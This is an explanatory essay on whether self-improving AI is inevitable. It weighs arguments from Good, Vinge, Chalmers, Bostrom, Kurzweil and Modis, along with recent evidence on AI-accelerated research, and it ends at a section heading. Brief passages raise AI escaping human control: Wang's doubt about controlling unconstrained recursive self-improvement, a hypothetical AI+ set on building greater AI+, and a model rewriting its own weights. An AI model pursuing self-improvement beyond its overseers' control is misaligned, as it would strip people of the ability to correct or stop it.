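# Is Self-Improving AI Inevitable? The Arguments, the Historical Record and the Limits of Forecasting

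## What does it mean to call self-improving AI inevitable?

Self-improving AI is artificial intelligence that does the research needed to produce better AI. The idea goes back to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual work would therefore also be better at designing machines, and its designs could lead to even better designers. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", a phrase that now means self-improvement in which each round makes the next one faster. Many people who take the idea seriously call it inevitable, often meaning that it will happen sooner or later unless a catastrophe stops it.

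One version of the claim is a single line long: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", wrote the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*. By the Singularity he meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the runaway change that would follow. He thought progress would continue even if every government lived in fear of it, because a ban on something so advantageous only ensures that somebody else gets it first. Thirty-two years later the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, wrote that "AGI is not inevitable". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across nearly all intellectual work.)

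The two statements mostly answer different questions. Aguirre describes what people are able to do and Vinge predicts what they will do, so it is consistent to think that humanity could hold back but won't. Aguirre argues that governments could control the research by controlling the chips, because the only known way to make powerful general AI requires enormous and expensive computations. He concedes that competition makes it very hard for any one party to stop alone, and that stopping would require governments to restrain companies and then agree to restrain themselves. In *Why is AGI/ASI Inevitable?*, Amy, a newcomer to the discussion forum LessWrong, asked whether people couldn't simply decide not to build such systems. A reply in *Why is AGI ASI inevitable* granted that in theory they could, but said the difficulty was whether that outcome is probable and how anyone would bring it about.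 It compared Amy's question to a child asking why people don't just choose not to have wars.

Vinge and Aguirre do disagree on one point. Vinge expects the research to continue even if the fear is already widespread and strong, while Aguirre explains how a refusal could work under the same conditions.

### How much self-improvement?

AI can contribute to AI research to widely varying degrees. In assisted research, people choose the questions and judge the results while AI systems write code and run experiments. In automated research, AI does the whole job, from the first idea to the finished successor. In a self-accelerating loop, AI also builds each successor faster than the one before.

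AI-assisted research already exists in 2026. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports an independent estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check that estimate. METR, the nonprofit that produced it, states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative.

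Automating AI research might not be enough to make progress accelerate. Suppose the first fully automated generation takes ten months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. Without physical limits, any number of generations would then fit within fifty months (10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50). But if improvements become harder to find as fast as the researchers become better at finding them, every generation takes ten months, and progress stays steady even with full automation.

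*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the technical work, makes a similar distinction. It counts improvement as recursive only if gains in a system strengthen its capacity to produce further gains, so repeated optimisation is not enough. Wen finds systems that retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce the next change, but no study that establishes reliable acceleration. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) describes a model that edited some of its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session began again from the original weights, so the model modified itself but did not build on earlier gains. Nobody appears to have replicated the result yet.

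"Self-improving" describes a process. Three neighbouring terms describe where the process might lead, and people often swap them around.

AGI is a level of ability, and authors set that level differently. *Making AI Inevitable* (Mark Fisher and John Severini, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or surpasses human-level intelligence across a range of tasks. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) defines it as automated systems that outperform humans on most tasks. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Nate Sharpe, 2025) sets the level at that of the smartest humans. A system could meet the lowest of these standards years before the highest, so a date for AGI means little without a definition.

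Superintelligence is a higher level of AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field. Here too, some definitions build in part of an argument. Andrea Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, defines superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that can outcompete humanity and "which no human can control". On that definition, a controllable superintelligence is impossible because a controllable system wouldn't count as one.

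Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, regardless of how well it performs on tests. A system could improve itself without being AGI if it excelled at AI research and little else. A collection of narrow systems might also transform an economy without improving themselves.

### Four meanings of "inevitable"

In the strictest sense, an event is inevitable if physical law requires it, as it requires hot tea to cool in a cold room. No law of physics requires anyone to build a data centre, and few people argue that self-improving AI is inevitable in this sense, though the inventor Ray Kurzweil comes close. Fisher and Severini recount that he traces a "Law of Accelerating Returns" from the Big Bang to the present and calls the Singularity our "destiny". Sharpe's reply that "inevitable" is "a choice, not a physical law" is right about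 this physical sense, but it doesn't settle whether self-improving AI is inevitable in other senses.

In a second, "choice-proof" sense, inevitable means that self-improving AI will happen whatever anyone chooses. This claim is associated with technological determinism, the view that human choices barely alter the course of technology. To refute it, a critic needs to identify only one workable way to stop the research, even if people are unlikely to choose it. Aguirre tries to provide one with a plan for controlling chips.

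Self-improving AI could also be called inevitable in the incentive sense, meaning that people's choices matter but their incentives leave little doubt about what they'll choose. For example, if one of two petrol stations on the same corner cuts its prices, the other owner could keep prices high but is very unlikely to. A critic of this claim has to show that the incentives are weaker than they look or that institutions can change them, as a law against selling below cost might do for the petrol stations.

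Finally, people say "inevitable" when they mean very probable. In this probability sense, the event might still not happen. Amy, the LessWrong newcomer, was convinced that AGI is coming but not that it is inevitable. These views are consistent, because someone who gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving still sees a 5% chance that it won't.

The claims get weaker in that order. Anyone who accepts the physical claim has to accept the rest, but an argument for a weaker claim doesn't establish a stronger one. Vinge's argument has this problem. He draws a choice-proof conclusion, that "we cannot prevent the Singularity", from the competitiveness of human beings and the possibilities of technology. But competitiveness is an incentive, so his premises, if right, show that people will not stop. He would need a further argument to show that they could not.

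Critics also need to be clear about which claim they are disputing. A single case of a society giving up a useful technology refutes the rule that no society ever can, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that self-improving AI is very likely to arrive.

Vinge's line is also a conditional. "If it can happen, it will" leaves open whether it can, and he allowed that it might not, for instance if the brain's computing power turned out to be far greater than most researchers believed. The overall probability is a product:

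P(it arrives) = P(it is possible) × P(someone builds it, if it is possible)

Someone who puts the first factor at 80% and the second at 90% gets a probability of 72%, which is short of inevitable. Raising the second factor to 100%, as Vinge does, gives only 80%.

### Dates and exceptions

Claiming that self-improving AI will arrive eventually is different from claiming that it will arrive by 2030. Good thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The century ended without one, but that didn't refute his general idea. Vinge said he'd be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. We can check that forecast once 2030 has passed, but no amount of waiting could refute a claim with no date. The undated claim is therefore safer but less informative, since a planner needs to know whether to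 prepare for next year or for the next century.

People can disagree about when powerful AI will arrive but agree about the rest. *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings, rejects the industry view that powerful AI is just years away. But it accepts that laboratories must "eventually" face the risks if they want to build general intelligence and then superintelligence. An executive who expects AGI by 2030 disagrees with the article mainly about timing.

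The exceptions to the claim matter as much as the date. "Unless catastrophe intervenes" covers events such as nuclear war or industrial collapse, which would end the research without anyone deciding to end it. "Unless we decide otherwise" covers a treaty or a moratorium. Someone who accepts only the first exception is saying that deliberate restraint will fail, while someone who also accepts the second has conceded most of what Aguirre wants. With enough exceptions, the claim becomes only that AI will arrive if it is possible and people keep trying until they succeed, which hardly anyone disputes.

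A decision might also delay self-improving AI rather than prevent it. The closing chapter of Keep The Future Human, the essay that contains Aguirre's proposal, leaves open the option of going further later, given strong safety guarantees and a global dialogue. A thirty-year moratorium would make a forecast for 2040 wrong, but it would not refute the claim that self-improving AI will eventually arrive.

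### Who holds which position

Fisher and Severini, both of Georgetown University's government department, sort people in the debate by whether they expect AI to transform society. They call those who do "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics", and they divide each camp into a strong and a weak wing.

Strong transformationalists treat the transformation as certain. Fisher and Severini put Vinge, Kurzweil, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman in this group. Weak transformationalists think the transformation is likely. Fisher and Severini's main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who said the outcome depended on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. He considered both conditions probable but not guaranteed.

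Weak skeptics are also willing to project technology over the long run, but they expect it to follow a different curve. Theodore Modis argues that anything subject to competition eventually meets a limit and so follows an S-curve, steep in the middle and flat at the end. In his view, Kurzweil has mistaken the steep middle for a permanent law. Modis's own forecasts can also be wrong. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%, but about 92% of Americans are now online.

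Strong skeptics distrust long-range thinking about AI. The economist Daron Acemoglu limits his estimates of AI's effects to ten years, and the philosopher Margaret Boden doubts the value of such thinking in general. Fisher and Severini put the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn in the same group, but their objection is that intelligence may be inherently biological. This is the least consistent part of the scheme, because it combines the belief that nobody can know whether self-improving AI will arrive with the belief that it cannot. Someone who holds the first belief has no grounds for confidence that it won't arrive.

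According to Fisher and Severini, every position rests on answers to three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, over what time frames technological prediction makes sense, and whether innovations (I) will outpace the bottlenecks (B) that hold them back. If B > I, the world stagnates; if B = I, it grows steadily; and if B < I, growth becomes self-reinforcing. A transformationalist needs a favourable answer to all three questions, and a strong transformationalist needs to be certain of each answer. Fisher and Severini also consider these questions beyond scientific proof. That now seems too strong for the third question, because METR's assessment offers direct evidence on it, though only for one company and a short period.

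The scheme has no obvious place for people who think self-improving AI is possible, perhaps imminent, but that humanity can refuse it. Aguirre and Sharpe hold this view. So does Miotti, who wants governments to prohibit superintelligence worldwide and points to a British bill of September 2026 and to legislation that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced in the United States. People can hold this view without being skeptical of rapid progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but adds that the laboratories could choose to stop.

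Skeptics see no need to refuse to build self-improving AI. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, argues that no realistic understanding of the technology supports the runaway scenario, and warns that hampering AI could deprive humanity of tools against dangers such as asteroids and pandemics.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, is harder to classify. In November 2026 he announced that superintelligence "is arriving", but ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that he also insisted "this path is not inevitable". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his doubt that humanity could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". He seems to reject an unrestrained loop and a handover of society to machines,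 but he hasn't said that his company should stop building superintelligence.

### Terms for talking about likelihood

Forecasters usually treat the probability of a one-off event as a degree of belief. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance of AGI by 2040 should regard 70 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if AGI arrives by then.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about eighty of them. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, so one prediction about self-improving AI, right or wrong, is little evidence of how well calibrated the person who made it is.

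A reference class is a set of past cases that someone compares with a new one, and the base rate is how often a given outcome occurred among them. If 30 of the last 100 restaurants to open in a town closed within a year, the base rate of early closure for the next one is 30%.

Self-improving AI is harder to classify than a restaurant. It could be grouped with technologies that promised a decisive military advantage, or with technologies that experts kept expecting within a few decades. There is no reason to think the two classes have the same base rate, and calculating the rates doesn't show which class to use. Kurzweil takes his pattern from the entire history of the universe, while Acemoglu looks no more than ten years ahead, so they would disagree about the forecast even if they agreed on every fact about present-day AI.

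## What are the arguments that it will come unless catastrophe intervenes?

A popular claim is that self-improving AI will arrive sooner or later unless a catastrophe stops it. Much of the reasoning behind it goes back to Good, Vinge, the philosopher David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom. None of them argued for quite that claim, since they allowed different exceptions, and each of their arguments needs a further premise to support it.

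### Good: machines that design machines

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began by asserting that the survival of humanity depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. His argument takes only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
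3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

An intelligence explosion requires a machine that can design something better than itself. Being better than people at designing machines doesn't obviously guarantee this, but Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that it does. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it is no better than the best machine people can design. But it can design a machine better than any that people can design, and therefore better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and so on.

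The argument assumes that the first machine already exists. Good separately forecast that somebody would probably build it by 2000. The argument also covers only what each machine could do. A machine able to design its successor might not do so, and Chalmers adds the condition that every machine "does what it is capable of". The popular claim therefore needs two more premises: that only a catastrophe would keep people from building the first machine, and that the machines will then use their ability to design successors.

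Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition Vinge quotes. This condition limits what people would gain from the explosion, but it isn't a reason to think the explosion won't happen.

In a 2012 reply to his critics, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers recounts how a teacher at a discussion in Berkeley parodied Good's reasoning. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone whom people have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers suggests that this might go wrong because it is far from clear that anyone can produce a superteacher, and because a teacher who is 10% better may not turn out pupils who are 10% better, especially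 as they near the limits of the brain. Defenders of Good have to show that machine design differs on both points. It plausibly does, since engineers can redesign a machine in ways that teachers can't redesign a brain, but this is a claim about engineering that Good's definition doesn't establish.

### Vinge: competition defeats every ban

Vinge's argument supplies a motive for building the machine:

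1. If people can build machines that match human intelligence, they can soon afterwards build machines that exceed it.
2. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
3. The advantage is so great that anyone who forbids an advance merely lets someone else get it first.
4. So if greater-than-human intelligence is possible, it will arrive.

The premise about advantage covers every advance in automation, however small. That makes a ban harder, because a government that wanted to forbid only the last step would have to identify it among many profitable improvements. Vinge also expected several routes to greater-than-human intelligence, which he took as a further reason for confidence: AI programs, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. But not every route supports the case for self-improving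 AI, because Vinge's prediction would also come true if biologists produced people of superhuman intellect.

He applied the same reasoning to safety rules. He thought that rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would therefore favour the more dangerous design.

Vinge described a future in which the Singularity never happens. In August 1992 the computer company Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants accepted an estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. A minority thought that the largest machines of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If they were right, or if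 the physicist Roger Penrose or the philosopher John Searle had a valid case against machine minds, the Singularity might never come.

Vinge described what would happen if computers were never to "wake up". Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work that further improvement required. The world would have very powerful computers and enjoy a golden age, but it would also be "an end of progress". This is a poor description of 2026, when AI systems already do part of the work of AI research.

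These possibilities are all discoveries about what machines can do. Vinge named no decision that could stop the Singularity, and "if it can happen, it will" makes no exception for catastrophe either. Adding that exception makes his conclusion weaker and more plausible. To support the popular claim, he would still need to show that such machines are possible and give evidence that bans fail. He cites no historical case of a failed ban.

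### Chalmers: from AI to AI++

Chalmers wanted an argument precise enough that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He uses three labels. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

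1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI before 2040, but he thought it would probably arrive before 2100.

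A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers divides defeaters into two kinds. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources. Motivational defeaters include a loss of interest and active prevention by legal, financial or military means.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in a commentary on a Chalmers talk, published by the think tank IEET, thought the qualification made the argument empty. Without an analysis of the defeaters, he wrote, it amounts to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)". Chalmers's paper does contain such an analysis, and his conclusion could turn out to be false. If human intelligence were already close to the highest level possible, the argument would be wrong. That limit would not count as a defeater,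 because the capacity to build AI++ would never have existed.

Pigliucci's complaint still has some force. Chalmers assumes that anyone with a capacity, enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances will use that capacity, which makes the step from "can" to "will" true by definition. The argument's substantive claims are about what people and machines are able to build, and they give no reason to expect that people or machines will want to build it.

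Chalmers has two arguments that people can build human-level AI. One starts from the brain:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will before long be able to emulate it, which means simulating its inner workings closely enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour.
3. An emulated brain would be AI.
4. So AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system of parts that obey laws, as every other organ of the body appears to be. Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that any computer could reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies that AI doesn't have to be a conventional computer. If the brain relies on special quantum processes, as Penrose holds, engineers could build a device that uses them too. Searle objected that even a perfect emulation might lack a mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour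 alone, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. He thinks a more important objection is that some nonphysical part of the mind drives behaviour and nobody could reproduce it. He sees little evidence for this but doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

The other argument starts from evolution:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
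2. If evolution produced it, people can produce AI before long.
3. So AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.

Evolution produced intelligence without any foresight or intelligence of its own, so engineers who have both should be able to do it much faster. But evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky. In a reply to Chalmers, Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that even if intelligence evolved only a handful of times in the whole universe, everyone intelligent enough to ask would find that it had evolved on their planet, so their own existence would tell them little about how hard it was. Chalmers accepted much of this in 2012. He agreed with them that the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses is better evidence, because it isn't subject to the same bias. But he made the evolution argument secondary and relied mainly on brain emulation.

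Emulation alone doesn't lead beyond the human level, however, because past a certain point, simulating a brain more accurately doesn't make the simulation more intelligent. For the step from AI to AI+, Chalmers relies on an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are. Chalmers's main argument that AI is possible therefore concerns emulation, while his argument that AI will improve concerns other technologies. The two arguments are compatible, but emulation is better evidence that human-level AI can exist than of how it will arrive.

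The step from AI+ to AI++ is a formal version of Good's argument. If each generation is at least δ times as intelligent as the one before, intelligence grows by a factor of at least δⁿ after n generations, so a hundredfold increase takes log 100 ÷ log δ generations. With gains of 10% each time (δ = 1.1), that comes to 49 generations. The crucial assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started.

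Some researchers doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, so Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't assume it is. The loop needs only a capacity that can be used to increase itself, such as programming ability, and another capacity that people care about and that rises with it. He adds that the loop could in principle start below the human level, with a limited system that can improve itself. This version fits self-improving AI better than the route through AI and AI+, because the loop could start with a narrow system that is good at AI research.

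### The replies to Chalmers

Chalmers's paper drew 26 responses in an academic symposium. By his count, about four endorsed the claim that an intelligence explosion is likely, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly skeptical and about seven were wholly skeptical. Only three of those seven engaged with his arguments in detail. Contributors to a symposium aren't a representative sample, so the count doesn't measure wider opinion.

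The economist Robin Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting. He thought existing trends would lead to superintelligence anyway, since IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and human culture keeps developing. Chalmers answered that three points a decade adds up to 90 points in 300 years, which might reach AI+ but nowhere near AI++. He considered cultural growth more powerful, but saw no argument that it would speed up enormously, as it would have to do to produce a leap like the one from mouse to human within a few centuries. If Hanson is right, superintelligence doesn't depend on a self-improvement loop.

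Prinz (2013), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, complained that the argument "proves both too much and too little". He borrowed Bostrom's idea that a superintelligent civilisation would run so many simulated worlds that most minds would live in one. Prinz reasoned that if superintelligence is likely, it has probably happened already and we are probably simulated ourselves. Our creators would then probably destroy us before we could threaten them. Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run unobserved and pose little danger to their creators. He also said he was happy with the limited conclusion that superintelligence will come absent defeaters. That conclusion would remain true even if Prinz were right that catastrophe is the expected outcome, but superintelligence would then be unlikely.

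Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, argued that a series of ever smaller improvements approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined the series so that each generation beats the last by at least a fixed margin. That definition leaves open whether such a series will exist, which depends on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers thought his argument might largely depend on that thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it.

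Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that ordinary computers can never create machines of a more powerful computational class, so ordinary AI can never lead to AI++. Chalmers answered that a single class might contain mice, apes and Einstein, which leaves plenty of room for superintelligence. Susan Greenfield feared that AI would lack understanding, Francis Heylighen that it would lack a body, and Chris Nunn that it would lack a culture. Chalmers thought that designers could supply all three.

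Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that the brain may be too complex to emulate. In response, Chalmers offered a rough timetable: until the end of this century to simulate cells and their connections very well, another century for the brain's remaining structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" weren't science. By these estimates, "before long" could mean centuries, and someone could accept every premise and not expect AI until the 2300s.

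The physicist Frank Tipler, one of the contributors, went much further than Chalmers and argued that the laws of physics make a singularity inevitable. In his view, the universe must end in a collapse that only artificial intelligence could steer in the way those laws require. Chalmers expected most physicists to question some of the steps. He also noted that the argument, even if sound, would show only that some intelligence not based on carbon must arise, and that it need not be superhuman.

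### Bostrom: every possible capability, eventually

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposed a general principle about technology, the technological completion conjecture. Applied to self-improving AI, it gives this argument:

1. Scientific and technological development will not effectively cease.
2. As long as it doesn't, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide (the conjecture).
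3. Automating AI research is such a capability, and some possible technology could provide it.
4. So people will eventually obtain the ability to automate AI research.

Bostrom proposed only the conjecture. Anyone who applies it to self-improving AI has to defend the other two premises separately.

Bostrom takes the conjecture seriously because he thinks choices about research change the order in which capabilities arrive but not which ones eventually do. If funders neglect one technology, either people will reach the same capability by an indirect route, or general progress will eventually make the neglected route so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed". The conjecture is compatible with a good deal of chance. Bostrom allows that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might come at a different time and place, or not at all.

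He gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might depend on a technology that is physically possible but so difficult that even endless effort would never produce it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continues.

Bostrom's reasoning about neglected technologies doesn't rule out a permanent ban on self-improving AI. Nobody objects if a small team eventually builds a neglected technology, but under a ban, governments would be looking for that team. His reasoning does suggest that a ban would become harder to enforce over time, as the effort needed to break it shrank. If automating AI research one day took only a few people and cheap equipment, inspectors would have much more to watch than they do while it takes a giant data centre.

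Bostrom's conjecture is about the eventual outcome, and he puts no date on it. He compares long-range prediction to following a traveller. Nobody may know where she will be an hour into the journey, but it can be quite predictable that she will have arrived after five hours.

He also points out that gaining a capability doesn't imply using it. A country can know how to build a weapon and never build one, and a laboratory could learn how to automate all of AI research and still keep people in charge of each step. The popular claim that self-improvement will happen therefore needs the further premise that someone who can start the process will do so.

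### Comparing the exceptions

| Author | What could stop it | Does a decision to refuse it count? | Time limit | What the popular claim adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Nobody builds the first machine | He doesn't discuss it | Probably by 2000 | Only catastrophe would prevent the first machine, and machines will use their ability |
| Vinge | It turns out to be impossible | No, because rivals would continue | 2030 | It is possible |
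| Chalmers | Disaster, lack of resources, loss of interest or active prevention | Yes | Within centuries | Neither loss of interest nor prevention will last |
| Bostrom | Research in general effectively ceases | Only if it ends research in general | None | It is possible, only catastrophe would end research, and someone will use the capability |

Chalmers allows the widest exceptions. His "defeaters", or things that could prevent the outcome, include a decision not to build AI as well as a nuclear war, so his conclusion is weaker than "inevitable absent catastrophe". Someone who was sure that humanity would permanently ban the research could accept his whole argument. He thinks motivational defeaters, such as choosing not to build AI, are the most likely kind, although he considers it far from obvious that there will be any.

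To reach the popular claim from Chalmers's argument, a proponent has to show that no refusal will last. Chalmers reports that cadets and staff at the West Point military academy agreed in a discussion that the United States government would not try to prevent AI+, because that would only make it more likely that a foreign power created it first. Their reasoning repeats Vinge's premise and assumes that the foreign power would not stop too. It was also the view of one group in one country, about a decision that nobody had yet faced.

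Another suggestion is that refusal will fail because a single AI+ that strongly values creating greater AI+ is enough. Chalmers accepts that this may be right if such a system is the first AI+. If others come first, they might keep it under control.

Bostrom's exception is narrower than Chalmers's but includes more than catastrophe. It applies only if research in general ends, which could result from a collapse of civilisation or a worldwide decision to give up science. A treaty that stopped only AI research would not qualify, and if it held forever, the conjecture would be false.

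Together, the arguments support something close to the popular claim. Chalmers offers reasons to think self-improving AI is possible, Vinge identifies a motive for building it, and Bostrom explains why a failure to build it in one decade needn't be permanent. But the combined argument depends on Vinge's premise that competition defeats every prohibition, which neither Chalmers nor Bostrom defends.

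### The argument from trends

Kurzweil argues from the pace of past technology. As Fisher and Severini explain, he accepts that any single technology grows rapidly for a time and then levels off in an S-curve. But because new technologies build on old ones, he thinks each S-curve is steeper than the last and that together they trace an exponential curve. He calls this pattern the law of accelerating returns. Extending the curve puts the Singularity in the mid-2040s.

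The historian Henry Adams extrapolated in this way before Kurzweil did. In 1904 he derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology as a whole from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, sets out his S-curve objection mathematically. In the simplest model, the rate of growth depends both on how much has already grown and on how much is left to grow:

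X(t) = M ÷ (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the final ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. At the start the curve is almost identical to an exponential. By the time it reaches 13% of the ceiling, the exponential is 15% higher, and Modis thinks most people would agree that the two are distinguishable by then. From the histories of American oil production, computer chips and world population, he estimates that growth starts to look explosive at between 7% and 13% of the ceiling. From there the quantity can increase at most about fourteenfold, which he considers too little for a singularity.

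According to Modis, Kurzweil grants that his exponentials will eventually become S-curves but says this will happen only after the Singularity, when it no longer matters. Modis rejects the idea of an endless cascade of S-curves because the small curves sit inside larger ones, which also level off. The dispute is therefore mostly about where the ceiling is, and Modis has not predicted ceilings well.

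Modis (2005), in *The end of the internet rush*, announced that the boom years of internet growth were over. At the time, 68% of Americans, 45% of Europeans and 8% of people elsewhere were online. In the 2012 chapter he still held that American use had reached its ceiling, at 72%. He thought that the European Union, then at 67%, would not rise much higher, and that the rest of the world would climb from 18% to a ceiling of 33% within ten years, with large further growth only later. This should have been an easy case for his method, because a share of the population can't exceed 100%. He had the right kind of curve but put the American ceiling at least 20 percentage points too low. Fisher and Severini note, however, that he called his 2005 forecast notional and recognised that later data could change it.

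They also argue that S-curves suit quantities with a natural maximum, and that applying them to the whole history of technology assumes what it should explain. The same criticism applies to Kurzweil's exponential. For self-improving AI, the height of the curve matters more than its shape, because AI could follow an S-curve exactly as Modis describes and still become good enough to automate AI research before levelling off. A trend in hardware doesn't settle the question either. Chalmers declined to rely on such trends because he thought the main bottleneck was finding the right algorithms.

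Modis limits his case to the twenty-first century and considers horizons of several hundred years better suited to fantasy. Chalmers's "within centuries" falls mostly outside that limit, so both could be right. Modis also argues that societies bring runaway trends under control, citing deaths in car accidents, AIDS and rapid population growth. If he is right, Kurzweil's argument, like Chalmers's, needs the additional premise that people who see the trend coming won't stop it.

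## Do inventions arrive once their prerequisites exist?

Bostrom's completion conjecture is about what people will eventually be able to do. Some writers make the bolder claim that inventions arrive soon after they become possible, and in much the same order everywhere. If they are right, the arrival of self-improving AI depends on good enough chips and methods, and hardly at all on what any one company or government decides.

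Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, defend the bolder claim. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. Their commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to check the history behind it. The argument runs:

1. Every invention depends on earlier ones, so technologies form a tree of dependencies that nobody designed.
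2. Different people often make the same invention at about the same time, without knowing of each other.
3. Societies that had no contact developed many of the same technologies.
4. So humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses.

They cite three pairs of inventors for the second step. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. In 1937 Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each filed papers for a telephone. Bell's was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's was the thirty-ninth.

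For the third step, Barnett and colleagues compare the Aztecs with the Spanish, who met in 1519 after more than 10,000 years of separate development. Both peoples had irrigated farming, street grids around central plazas, a concept of zero, currency, tax officials and standing armies. From these similarities, they infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

They also estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

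The first step of the argument, that inventions depend on earlier ones, is sound but shows very little. The hourglass required glass, but having glass didn't guarantee that anyone would make an hourglass. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes a chart of over 1,550 technologies and more than 1,700 links between them. Its author agrees that technologies depend on one another, but doesn't think anyone can use the chart to predict the next big invention.

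The GPT-4 example is a single case, and the model required more than computing power. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Drago points out that Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind modern language models, though that wasn't the most profitable course. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. "Decades" is a guess, but different choices could plausibly have stretched a gap of two years to five or ten.

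### Counting the multiples

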